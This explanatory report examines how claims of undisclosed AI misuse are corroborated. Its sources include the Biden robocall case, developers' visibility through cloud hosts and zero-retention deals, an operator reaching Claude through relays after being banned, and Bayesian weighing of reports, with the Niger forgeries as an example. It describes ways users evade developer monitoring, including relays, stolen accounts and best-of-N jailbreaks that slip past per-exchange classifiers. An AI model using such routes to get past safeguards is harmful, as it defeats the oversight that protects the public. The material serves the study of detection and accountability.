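# Independent corroboration of undisclosed misuse of AI models by partners and downstream users

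## What counts as undisclosed misuse of an AI model?

Companies that train AI models seldom deal with everyone who uses them, because they sell access through cloud hosts, resellers and businesses that build products on the models, as well as directly. They publish rules on what all these users may do, but some users break the rules and don't disclose it. The developer may then learn of the breach from a journalist, a forensic analyst or a regulator, or may never learn of it. Corroboration means checking a claim of misuse against further evidence. An American election case from January 2024 was early and fairly simple, but it had many of the features of the harder cases in 2025 and 2026.

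### The Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a robocall. A voice like President Joe Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would use it up. The caller ID showed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had not authorised the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, later counted 9,581 calls in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined the man responsible.

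Pindrop, a firm that sells software for detecting voice fraud, tried to identify the program that had generated the voice in the Biden robocall. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), by the firm's chief executive, describes the method. Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from a 39-second clip, cut the clip into 155 segments of a quarter of a second, and reduced the sound to a numerical profile of the traces that speech synthesis leaves behind. It then compared that profile with 122 text-to-speech systems. Pindrop reported a 99% match with ElevenLabs, a startup that sells voice cloning, "or a TTS system using similar components". Most news reports left out that qualification, which made them less accurate.

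One unnamed person told Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*) that ElevenLabs heard of Pindrop's result within days, traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. The company told them that it could not comment on specific incidents, but the broadcaster KION later reported that ElevenLabs had confirmed deactivating the account.

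Investigators used another route, phone records, to find the caller. The state attorney general's office asked the Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms body that follows calls back from carrier to carrier, to find where these had started. The trail led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier for many of the calls, and to its customer Life Corporation, both in Texas, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Life then told the FCC that a sister company had sent the calls for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer. On 23 February a New Orleans street magician, Paul Carpenter, said publicly that Kramer had hired him to make the recording. His evidence was text messages and a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father, according to MPR News' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI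 robocall* (2024). Three days later Kramer admitted it. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

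### From developer to downstream user

The developer is the company that trained the model and sets its terms of use. Here that is ElevenLabs, and in most of the later cases it is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A partner is an organisation with a contract to host, distribute or build on the model, such as Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure OpenAI. A customer is a person or organisation that buys access from the developer or a partner. Carpenter was a very small customer of ElevenLabs.

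A downstream user reaches the model through a partner's or customer's product and has no contract with the developer. The US Department of Defense, for instance, offers its staff a version of ChatGPT on an internal platform, GenAI.mil. An employee who uses it is a downstream user, because it was the department that made the agreement with OpenAI. Kramer was not a downstream user, because he never touched the software and bought only a finished recording.

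Two kinds of intermediary complicate the chain. A reseller sells access to a model, with or without the developer's permission. Carahsoft, which supplies software to US government agencies, works with permission, since its purchasing file for those agencies contains Anthropic's customer terms. A relay forwards requests to hide the true sender. A typical one would hold a stock of ordinary consumer subscriptions and pass strangers' requests through them, so that the developer sees only the subscriber. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans such relaying, along with unauthorised resale. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the ban as one of two new restrictions on the abuse of paid access, in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) ("Anthropic has banned the resale and proxying of access to Claude"). The new version of the policy took effect on 12 November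 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* noted.

A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what people may use its models for. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits input to its products, including customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products. Anthropic has no direct agreement with those end users, so the obligation has to be passed on to them through contracts. Anthropic's terms bind the customer "and its Users", and the customer is responsible for both.

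### A rule, a breach and silence

Misuse is use of a model that breaks a usage policy, contract or law that applied to the user. It is undisclosed if the responsible party has not reported it to the developer.

ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians' voices only for humour or mockery that a listener would plainly recognise as parody. The robocalls broke that rule, since they depended on voters believing the voice was Biden's. Kramer's acquittal does not change this. The jury decided whether he had committed voter suppression or impersonated a candidate under New Hampshire law, not whether the recording broke ElevenLabs's terms. Anyone who reports "misuse" has to name the rule, because the same act can break one rule and comply with another.

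Kramer sent Carpenter a link to the news of the calls with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said that Kramer had told him to delete the script and their emails, which he did. ElevenLabs had already closed the account before either man spoke publicly.

Misuse is undisclosed when nobody has told the developer about it, even if a partner knows what its customer is doing or has approved it. Keeping quiet about permitted work is not misuse. For example, a law firm breaks no rule by not telling anyone which model it uses for drafting.

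### Where the definition is hard to apply

A use that the customer's contract allows is not misuse, even if the public policy forbids it. Anthropic's policy bans tracking people without their consent through their communications or associations, so a reader of the policy alone would call an intelligence agency's analysis of foreign targets a breach. But Anthropic reserves the right to write different terms for governments. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes foreign intelligence analysis as something the company may allow selected agencies to do, while it keeps its bans on domestic surveillance, weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The public policy is therefore only a first guess at what a contract contains.

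Outsiders rarely see the contract, and even a document that reaches them may be misleading. The Intercept (2026) obtained Pentagon paperwork that described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline a request. A Pentagon spokesman replied that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Both accounts can be true if the paperwork was a draft or has lapsed.

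It is sometimes unclear whose rules applied. OpenAI's usage policy banned military use until January 2024, but the Pentagon was testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, according to unnamed sources in a WIRED story summarised by Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Microsoft confirmed that it had opened the service to the US government that year and said that its own terms of service covered it. If only Microsoft's terms bound the Pentagon, the tests broke no rule. If OpenAI's policy also applied to Microsoft's customers, they probably broke that policy, and it would then matter whether anyone had told OpenAI.

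Misuse is also hard to identify when it depends on disputed questions of law. The Pentagon has asked AI companies to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", which prevents them from adding their own restrictions, as Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* explained. The law is then the only limit, so a dispute over whether surveillance was legal is also a dispute over whether it was misuse. Small differences in the wording of ordinary policies create the same problem. OpenAI has restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for monitoring that some authority has approved, whereas Anthropic restricts domestic surveillance as such, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI later said publicly that its agreement for classified work prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and that it relies on contract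 terms and its own security-cleared staff to enforce those limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

It makes sense to report how a model was used separately from whether that use was allowed. Investigators can establish that an agency used a particular model to monitor particular people while lawyers still disagree about whether the agency was allowed to. Calling this "misuse" claims more than the evidence supports, but writing "no evidence of misuse" is just as bad because it hides what the investigators established.

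Use of a stolen account meets the definition. Anthropic's policy forbids stolen payment methods and any way around its log-in process, so the thief breaks the rules by gaining access and does not report it. The developer could blame the wrong person, because its records will show the name of the account's owner, much as the caller ID on the Biden calls showed the number of a woman who had no part in them. Attribution, the judgement about who is behind an activity, therefore needs evidence beyond the name on the account. If the owner notices the theft and tells the developer, the misuse is no longer undisclosed. An owner who notices and says nothing, perhaps from embarrassment, has not committed the thief's breach but does help to keep it hidden.

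A partner may not know what its own customers do. Kramer said of the two Texas phone companies that they "had no idea what I was doing". Anthropic anticipated something similar in its March 2024 terms for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud service, Vertex. The customer had to use "reasonable efforts" to keep its own users within the policy, and Anthropic received data on the volume of use but not the content, so both could easily miss a breach by one of those users. What developers can observe varies a good deal between arrangements. The downstream user's act is still undisclosed misuse, because the definition depends on whether the party responsible for the breach has disclosed it, and that party has not. The partner has concealed nothing until it learns of the breach, after which ignorance no longer excuses its silence. Whether it has broken a duty of its own depends on how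 hard it tried to find out, and what counts as "reasonable" is open to dispute.

### Independent corroboration, and the usual course of a case

Independent corroboration of a claim is support from a source that does not derive from the claim's original source. The robocall shows that a claim can have much less support than it appears to once derivative sources are excluded.

By the end of January 2024, several results pointed to ElevenLabs, including Pindrop's comparison of 122 systems. Pindrop had also run its cleaned-up recording through ElevenLabs' public detector, which gave an 84% likelihood that ElevenLabs' tools had made it. Bloomberg's reporters also got 84%, but they tested Pindrop's cleaned copy, so their result only repeated Pindrop's check. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, used the same detector and reached the same conclusion. The detector gave 2%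 for the recording that the attorney general's office had supplied, and PolitiFact got the same result when it repeated that test in March.

The low score is only weak evidence that the audio wasn't made with ElevenLabs. A moderator on the company's support forum acknowledged that the detector works poorly on anything but the original file, and this was a phone recording. The score also rose from 2% to 84% after someone else processed the audio, so the detector gives little basis for confidence either way.

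Better support came from ElevenLabs and Carpenter, who did not need to analyze the audio. ElevenLabs could search its users' accounts for the recording. Pindrop prompted that search, but the account records were still evidence independent of Pindrop's analysis. Carpenter said he had used ElevenLabs and that the job took under 20 minutes and cost $1. Pindrop's finding had been public for four weeks, so he could have been repeating it, but he was describing his own work, and his messages and payment records supported the rest of his story. The FCC's order is not a further source on this point, because it cites Pindrop's article and an NBC report on Carpenter for the statement that he used ElevenLabs. The attorney general's office was careful not to treat press reports as confirmation, saying on 6 February that it knew of the reports about ElevenLabs but could not confirm them.

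The evidence against Kramer was stronger. Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena, which led to him as the client, is dated 7 February, more than two weeks before Carpenter, a magician, spoke publicly. The phone companies' business records and Carpenter's text messages therefore linked Kramer to the calls independently. A separate literature on method covers how much weight such agreement deserves and how to treat sources that only partly overlap.

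These cases usually begin when someone outside the developer notices a signal, such as a strange call, a leaked document, or a product that behaves suspiciously like someone else's model. Someone then checks the signal against other evidence, ideally of a different type. If the claim holds up, the resulting finding should specify the model, the act, the rule broken and the person or organisation responsible, with a separate degree of confidence for each. Pindrop's finding in January covered only the model. The action that follows depends on what is at stake. Anthropic's listed responses include warnings, limits on use, suspension and termination.

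In practice the stages overlap. ElevenLabs suspended the account about four weeks before the public learned who had ordered the recording, which seems defensible because a suspension is easy to reverse. The FCC also acted before that person was publicly known, confirming on 8 February 2024 that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated voices. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that in July ElevenLabs arranged to use deepfake-detection tools from Reality Defender to strengthen its safeguards. The fine against Kramer took until September, after subpoenas to the companies and individuals involved and a recorded interview in which he described writing the script himself.

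## What can a developer see of how its partners and their customers use a model?

ElevenLabs could search its own records for the Biden recording because Carpenter had bought his access directly from the company. Anyone who reaches a model through another company leaves fewer traces with the developer, and sometimes none. How much the developer sees depends mainly on which company runs the computers that answer the requests and how long that company keeps the text.

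An investigator would want the content (the prompts and the model's responses), the customer's identity, and metadata about the requests, such as their time, volume, network address and payment. Different companies may hold these records, and the content usually disappears first.

### Buying from the developer

A developer can see use most directly through its API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The developer holds all of these requests and the model's responses, at least temporarily. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic deletes API content within 30 days unless it needs the content for longer to enforce its usage policy, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* For Anthropic's app in Slack, the workplace chat service, the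 app directory listing gives retention periods of up to two years for prompts and responses that Anthropic's systems flag as violations, and up to seven years for the scores those systems assign.

The developer keeps unflagged text for about a month. If a newspaper spends two months on a story about misuse, the developer will probably have deleted the conversations before anyone asks about them.

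Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the developer does not store their prompts and responses after answering. The developer still knows who these customers are, what they pay and how heavily they use the model, but it can't go back and read what they asked.

### Cloud hosts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. It runs them in accounts that its own staff operate and the developers cannot access, according to its guide to data protection. AWS stores no prompts or responses for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever settings the customer chooses, according to its *Data retention*. For most OpenAI models it keeps the traffic that its classifiers flag, and for Claude Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, it keeps all traffic, in both cases for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds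 that AWS does not share the stored text with the developer in either case. If AWS suspects abuse, it writes to the address on the customer's account, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

Google offers Claude and OpenAI's models on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Prompt logging for other companies' models is off by default, according to Google Cloud, except for models that Google designates "Advanced AI". These include every version of Claude Fable and OpenAI's current flagship models, and Google logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

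It is unclear whether Anthropic can read those logs. Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring still says that customers of Fable 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data is in Google's cloud. Both could be right if Anthropic's software analyses the logs there, since Google mentions that model providers run automated tools on the logged data. Google Cloud also describes a way to share logs of certain models with their developers. The requirement may instead be out of date, since Amazon dropped a similar one during 2026.

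Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that offers AI models, treats OpenAI and Anthropic very differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises customers that their prompts and responses are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's text for review, first by AI and then, where necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can apply to have the storage of their text and the human review switched off, though Microsoft has warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers.

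Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, even when it runs on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic can review the content that its safety systems flag, and it keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and volume of use. Anthropic therefore sees far more of a Claude customer on Azure than OpenAI sees of a customer using OpenAI's models there. The Pentagon tested OpenAI models through Azure in 2023. If Microsoft's terms were similar then, OpenAI could not have checked for itself whether the tests broke its ban on military use.

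### Products, resellers, classified networks and downloads

When a business builds a product on a model, its users' requests normally reach the developer under the business's account. OpenAI's records include profiles of people who use its services directly, such as a customer's own staff, but not of strangers who use the customer's app. The business may know who those people are, but it may also have kept no records or prefer not to check. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention (ZDR) responsible for their users' compliance, and AWS holds Bedrock customers responsible for their end users' inputs and outputs.

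When someone uses a model through a reseller or relay, the developer can keep whatever text the terms of the intermediary's account allow. Anthropic stores conversations on consumer subscriptions, so if a relay uses those, Anthropic has the text but under a misleading name. If the relay goes through a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer, the name is still misleading and Anthropic doesn't keep the text. Developers have ways of finding such accounts from patterns in their traffic.

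Public documents contain much less about classified government networks. Governments keep these networks separate from the public internet, so the logs presumably stay with the agency or its contractor, and only staff with security clearance could read them. OpenAI relies on contract terms and its own cleared staff for classified work, which suggests that it expects to see some of that work, though how much it sees depends on the contract.

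A developer can't see how people use its open-weight model unless they tell it, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's involvement. Even a cloud host may not monitor such models closely. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention rules it applies to OpenAI's other models. This is understandable, since a customer who objected to retention could run gpt-oss elsewhere.

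| Route | Who holds the text, and for how long | Who holds identity and metadata | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer, up to 30 days, longer if flagged; nobody under ZDR | Developer | Everything except text under ZDR |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nobody | AWS | No text |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | No text |
| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | AWS, flagged text only, up to 30 days | AWS | No text |
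| Google, Claude Fable | Google, up to 30 days | Google | Unclear |
| Foundry, OpenAI models | Microsoft, samples for human review | Microsoft | No text |
| Foundry, Claude | Anthropic, under its own retention rules | Microsoft and Anthropic | Flagged text, classifier scores, contact details, volume of use |
| Customer's product | Customer, if it keeps logs, plus the provider underneath | Customer | The customer's account, seldom its users |
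| Reseller or relay | Intermediary, if it keeps logs, plus the provider underneath | Intermediary, if anyone | An account that hides the real user |
| Classified network | Probably the government or its contractor | Probably the government | Whatever the contract allows |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Nothing |

### Checking text without storing it

A provider can screen text that it never stores. A misuse classifier is a program, often itself an AI model, that scores text for signs of misuse such as fraud or weapons work. It reads the prompt while the prompt is still in working memory, and it can read the response as the main model produces it. If the score is high enough, the system may block the answer. The provider can keep the score after the text is gone. Microsoft's automated review of OpenAI models works without storing prompts, and Anthropic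 keeps classifier results for its zero data retention (ZDR) customers to enforce its usage policy.

The weakness of this method is that the classifier judges each exchange separately. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a subtler pattern to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

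Stored scores might well expose the first attacker, since hundreds of high scores on one account would stand out. They would probably not reveal the second, because a system administrator could have good reasons to ask any of those questions.

### What zero data retention takes from an investigation

Suppose a newspaper reports in October that a company with zero data retention (ZDR) used a model in July to monitor its critics. The developer can confirm that the company was a customer and estimate how much it used the model. Google, for instance, still records billing data and token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled) for ZDR projects, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. The developer may also have classifier scores from July.

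These records would reveal little about whether the company had misused the model. Low scores would be weak evidence that it had done nothing wrong, since monitoring critics can look much like summarising the news. High scores might be false alarms, and nobody could check by reading the conversations. The developer also could not run an improved classifier over the old traffic. When a developer reports that it found no evidence of misuse, readers need to know what it was able to search.

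Ordinary retention would not have helped much in this example, because the 30 days would have run out in August. Retention is useful when a tip arrives within 30 days, or when a classifier flagged the text at the time and the developer kept it.

ZDR has exceptions, most clearly for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps for manual review any images that its systems flag as possible abuse, because US law requires it to report them, and AWS may also store and review such images. The definition of ZDR in Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows storage "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse", which gives the company a good deal of discretion. Some features also store data regardless of the agreement. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

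OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, and it can only capture what the customer does afterwards. This would help when a customer's users are causing the trouble, but much less when the customer itself is the suspect, since the notice would give it a chance to stop or go elsewhere.

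### The platform for life-science researchers

A September 2026 threat report from Anthropic describes a request that one of the company's safety classifiers blocked that May. Anthropic's investigators found that the request would normally have come through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform reached Claude through relays and a ZDR service, so Anthropic could not see who was asking or, afterwards, what they had asked.

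The people who built the platform were easier to investigate because they used Claude for their own work through resellers and false accounts outside the ZDR channel. In that work they referred to academic researchers as their customers, so much of what Anthropic knows about the platform's users seems to come from the builders' conversations. If the builders had kept all their own work inside the ZDR channel, Anthropic might have had little evidence beyond one blocked request.

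Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and notified other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic is the only source for this account, and outsiders can't check it because the company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the ZDR partners. Anthropic also had an interest in the subject, because when it published the report it had already spent three months defending a rule that customers must let it keep data. That is a reason to treat the report's framing with some caution, though the arrangement is plausible and uses nothing that the published terms rule out technically.

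### New rules for the most capable models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform. Customers who insisted on zero data retention had to use older models. Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their text to Anthropic, where people might review it. For every earlier Bedrock model, such data had stayed inside AWS, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. That spring, in an earlier version of its documentation, AWS had said that its abuse checks involved no human review of prompts or responses.

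According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention change, even as it sold the model to customers. Several outlets carried the story, but it came from a single report in The Verge.

AWS has since reversed its part of the arrangement. It now keeps Fable traffic itself, its own staff do any human review, and the old setting that permitted sharing has no effect.

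On 19 August, OpenAI announced a different approach called Private Safety Processing. The logs stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds, and automated systems look for patterns across many requests. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem but doesn't see the text, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more.

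On 1 September Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with ZDR.

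*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented this as a retreat after pressure from customers. The retreat was partial, because thirty-day data retention remains the default for these models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in *Covered Models* on 9 November. The temporary exemption on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026.

### Privacy and safety

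The argument for limiting what developers see is strong even when customers have nothing to hide. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold other people's confidential information under rules about who may read it, and a patient whose notes pass through a model never agreed to let an AI company keep a copy. Stored text can leak, and courts and governments can demand it, but nobody can hand over text that was never stored. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, would not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how Anthropic handles the data. The article also raised the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad.

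Anthropic has tried to address some of these worries. Its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, when there is a reason such as a flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. These controls reduce the risk of employees prying, but they would not protect the data from a lawful demand.

The case for retention is that some misuse only shows up across many requests. The argument is partly that retention protects customers, since some of the abuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Anthropic also expected to lose customers over the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and admitted that the policy posed "real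 risks to our business success". A company doesn't usually make its best product harder to buy without a reason, so the argument deserves some weight.

Systems that leave the logs with the customer seem a good compromise when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials or one employee is breaking the rules, because the customer wants to know about it. They work less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Under Anthropic's design, the alert goes to the organisation with the most reason to ignore it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also notes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". OpenAI's design at least gives OpenAI a category and a severity, which may be enough to suspend an account but would not show what the customer did.

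Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement powers still apply to these customers, and it restricts the temporary exemption to organisations it considers eligible, for their own internal business use. This arrangement relies heavily on vetting. Somebody's vetting had already failed in the case of the life-science platform, whose users were still reaching Claude through partners with ZDR after Anthropic had banned the operator.

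## How do investigators weigh several reports together?

The conversations are often gone by the time anyone asks about them, so investigators have to work with other evidence, such as a news story, an invoice, a spike in traffic or a former employee's account. Each of these usually has a possible innocent explanation. Investigators can sometimes build a strong case by combining them, but only if they don't all trace back to the same source, and a shared source is easy to miss.

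### Odds and likelihood ratios

In an invented example with made-up numbers, someone alleges that a company used a model to monitor its critics, against the developer's usage policy. The investigator thinks about one in twenty such allegations is true, so the prior odds, meaning the odds before looking at the evidence, are 1 to 19.

A newspaper then publishes a story that relies on an insider. The investigator estimates that such a story would appear 40% of the time if the allegation were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Dividing 40 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 8. A ratio of 1 would mean the story had no bearing on the allegation, however striking it was, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence against the allegation. The developer's billing records also show a jump in the company's use during the weeks in question, and the investigator gives this jump a ratio of 5.

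The rule for combining them is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

Multiplying these gives odds of 1/19 × 8 × 5 = 40/19, a probability of 40/59, or about 68%. The news story alone would have raised the probability to about 30% and the billing pattern alone to about 21%, so the allegation is more likely true than false only when the two are combined.

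Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the items are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. If an investigator supposes the claim to be true, learning of one item must not change how probable the other is, and the same must hold if the investigator supposes it to be false. Such items can still tend to agree, as two honest witnesses to a fire will because there was a fire. The newspaper story and the billing pattern in the example might fail this test. If the insider works in the accounts department and went to the newspaper because she had seen the bill, the two items overlap, and multiplying 8 by 5 counts part of the evidence twice.

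### When a rival newspaper runs the same story

Suppose a rival newspaper also publishes the allegation. If its reporting were fully independent and as good as the first newspaper's, its ratio would also be 8, and the odds would rise to 320 to 19, a probability of 94%.

But newspapers follow each other. Let d be the probability that the rival simply repeats the original story, which it would do whether or not the story was true. Otherwise it does its own reporting, and publishes with probability 0.4 if the allegation is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio for the rival's story is then

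(d + (1 − d) × 0.4) / (d + (1 − d) × 0.05)

With d = 0.5, this is 0.7/0.525, or 1.33. The odds rise from 40:19 to about 53:19, and the probability rises from 68% to about 74%. So a newspaper that might well be copying adds about six percentage points, compared with 26 for an independent one.

| Probability that the rival is copying (d) | Ratio for its story | Probability that the allegation is true |
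|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 68% |

A 10% chance of copying cuts the likelihood ratio from 8 to 3.2, which is most of the loss that certain copying would cause. Independent reporters would seldom confirm a false story, so a confirmation of a false story is probably a copy.

Investigators rarely count silence, though it is also evidence. If the rival knew about the story and published nothing, the ratio is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, for any d below 1, and the probability falls from 68% to 57%. Newspapers don't usually announce that they looked into a story and couldn't confirm it, so published stories alone overstate the evidence.

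An investigator can often find out more about whether one report relied on another by comparing their contents. If a rival outlet's story includes details that the original lacked, or draws on a different insider or document, the outlet probably did some of its own reporting. Shared mistakes suggest copying, and scholars have long used them to work out which medieval manuscripts scribes copied from which.

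### Uranium from Niger

The standard example of circular reporting is the claim that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger, which the American and British governments made before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

The CIA issued its first report of a deal for Iraq to obtain uranium on 15 October 2001. It issued a more detailed report on 5 February 2002, with the purported text of the agreement, and another on 25 March. All three came from one foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A week after the February report, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote its own paper using the same information. Vice President Dick Cheney read that paper and asked the CIA for its view. CIA analysts told him that the information came "exclusively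 from a foreign government service report that lacks crucial details".

France then seemed to confirm the story. In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that his government had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. This would have been good corroboration, since France had its own intelligence services and no wish to help Washington make the case for war. But on 4 March 2003 the United States learned that the French assessment came from the same documents, so d in the formula was 1. The political news site Talking Points Memo wrote that many of the reports on Niger came from the same tainted source.

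The documents were forgeries. An Italian journalist had given copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and analysts at the State Department doubted them almost at once. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in its *Niger Conclusions* (2004) that CIA analysts should have tried to get copies then, and that even once the CIA and the DIA had them, analysts at both failed to look closely enough to see "the obvious problems". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received the documents in February 2003 and found within a few weeks that their form, contents and signatures didn't match those of genuine letters from Niger's government. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its original reports had also been based on the forgeries.

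Someone counting items at the end of 2002 would have found three CIA reports, a DIA paper, a French statement and a set of documents, all six of which came from one forger's work.

The British evidence is harder to judge. President George W. Bush attributed the claim to the British government in his State of the Union address in January 2003. But the CIA had already told the British it had reservations about the claim, and had persuaded the White House to drop a similar line from a speech the previous October. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official British inquiry, found that Britain had intelligence "from several different sources" that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. It also found that Britain didn't have the forged documents when it made its assessment, "and so the fact of the forgery does not undermine it".

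That last inference is weak. The CIA had no copies either when it issued its reports in 2001 and 2002, but those reports still depended on the documents because a foreign service had passed on their contents. Britain could have received the same contents in a similar way. It has never disclosed its sources, so outsiders can't estimate how much they overlapped. The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* quoted a French official who said his country's experts had thought the British statement "totally crazy because, in our view, there was no backup for this". This seems to conflict with what the French foreign ministry had told the Americans, and the official had an obvious reason to distance France from the mistake.

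Some of the evidence was independent of the forgeries. Everyone accepts that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican went to Niger in February 1999. The Butler Review thought it credible that he went for uranium, which made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. Iraq told the IAEA that he had visited four African countries and had delivered an invitation to Niger's president. His travel report and an interview with him supported Iraq's account. But either purpose would explain the visit, so its likelihood ratio is not far above 1. The export figure is a reason for a higher prior probability that he went for uranium, but it isn't another report that he did.

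American analysts also drew opposite conclusions from the same report. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to investigate. A former prime minister told Wilson that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and had taken its interest in "expanding commercial relations" to mean uranium, but that they had not discussed the subject. *Niger Conclusions* says that most analysts thought Wilson's report made the deal more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to be willing or able to sell. The two groups therefore gave the report likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1.

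The committee considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect, until the documents turned up in October 2002, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, which seems fair. The worse failure came afterwards, when American officials could check where the reports came from and kept repeating the claim.

### Witnesses who may be unreliable

The Niger reports failed because they shared an origin. Witnesses can also be independent of one another but unreliable, and philosophers have studied how strongly their agreement supports a claim. The main work is by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, especially their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model, each witness either reports the truth or answers at random, and the investigator doesn't know which.

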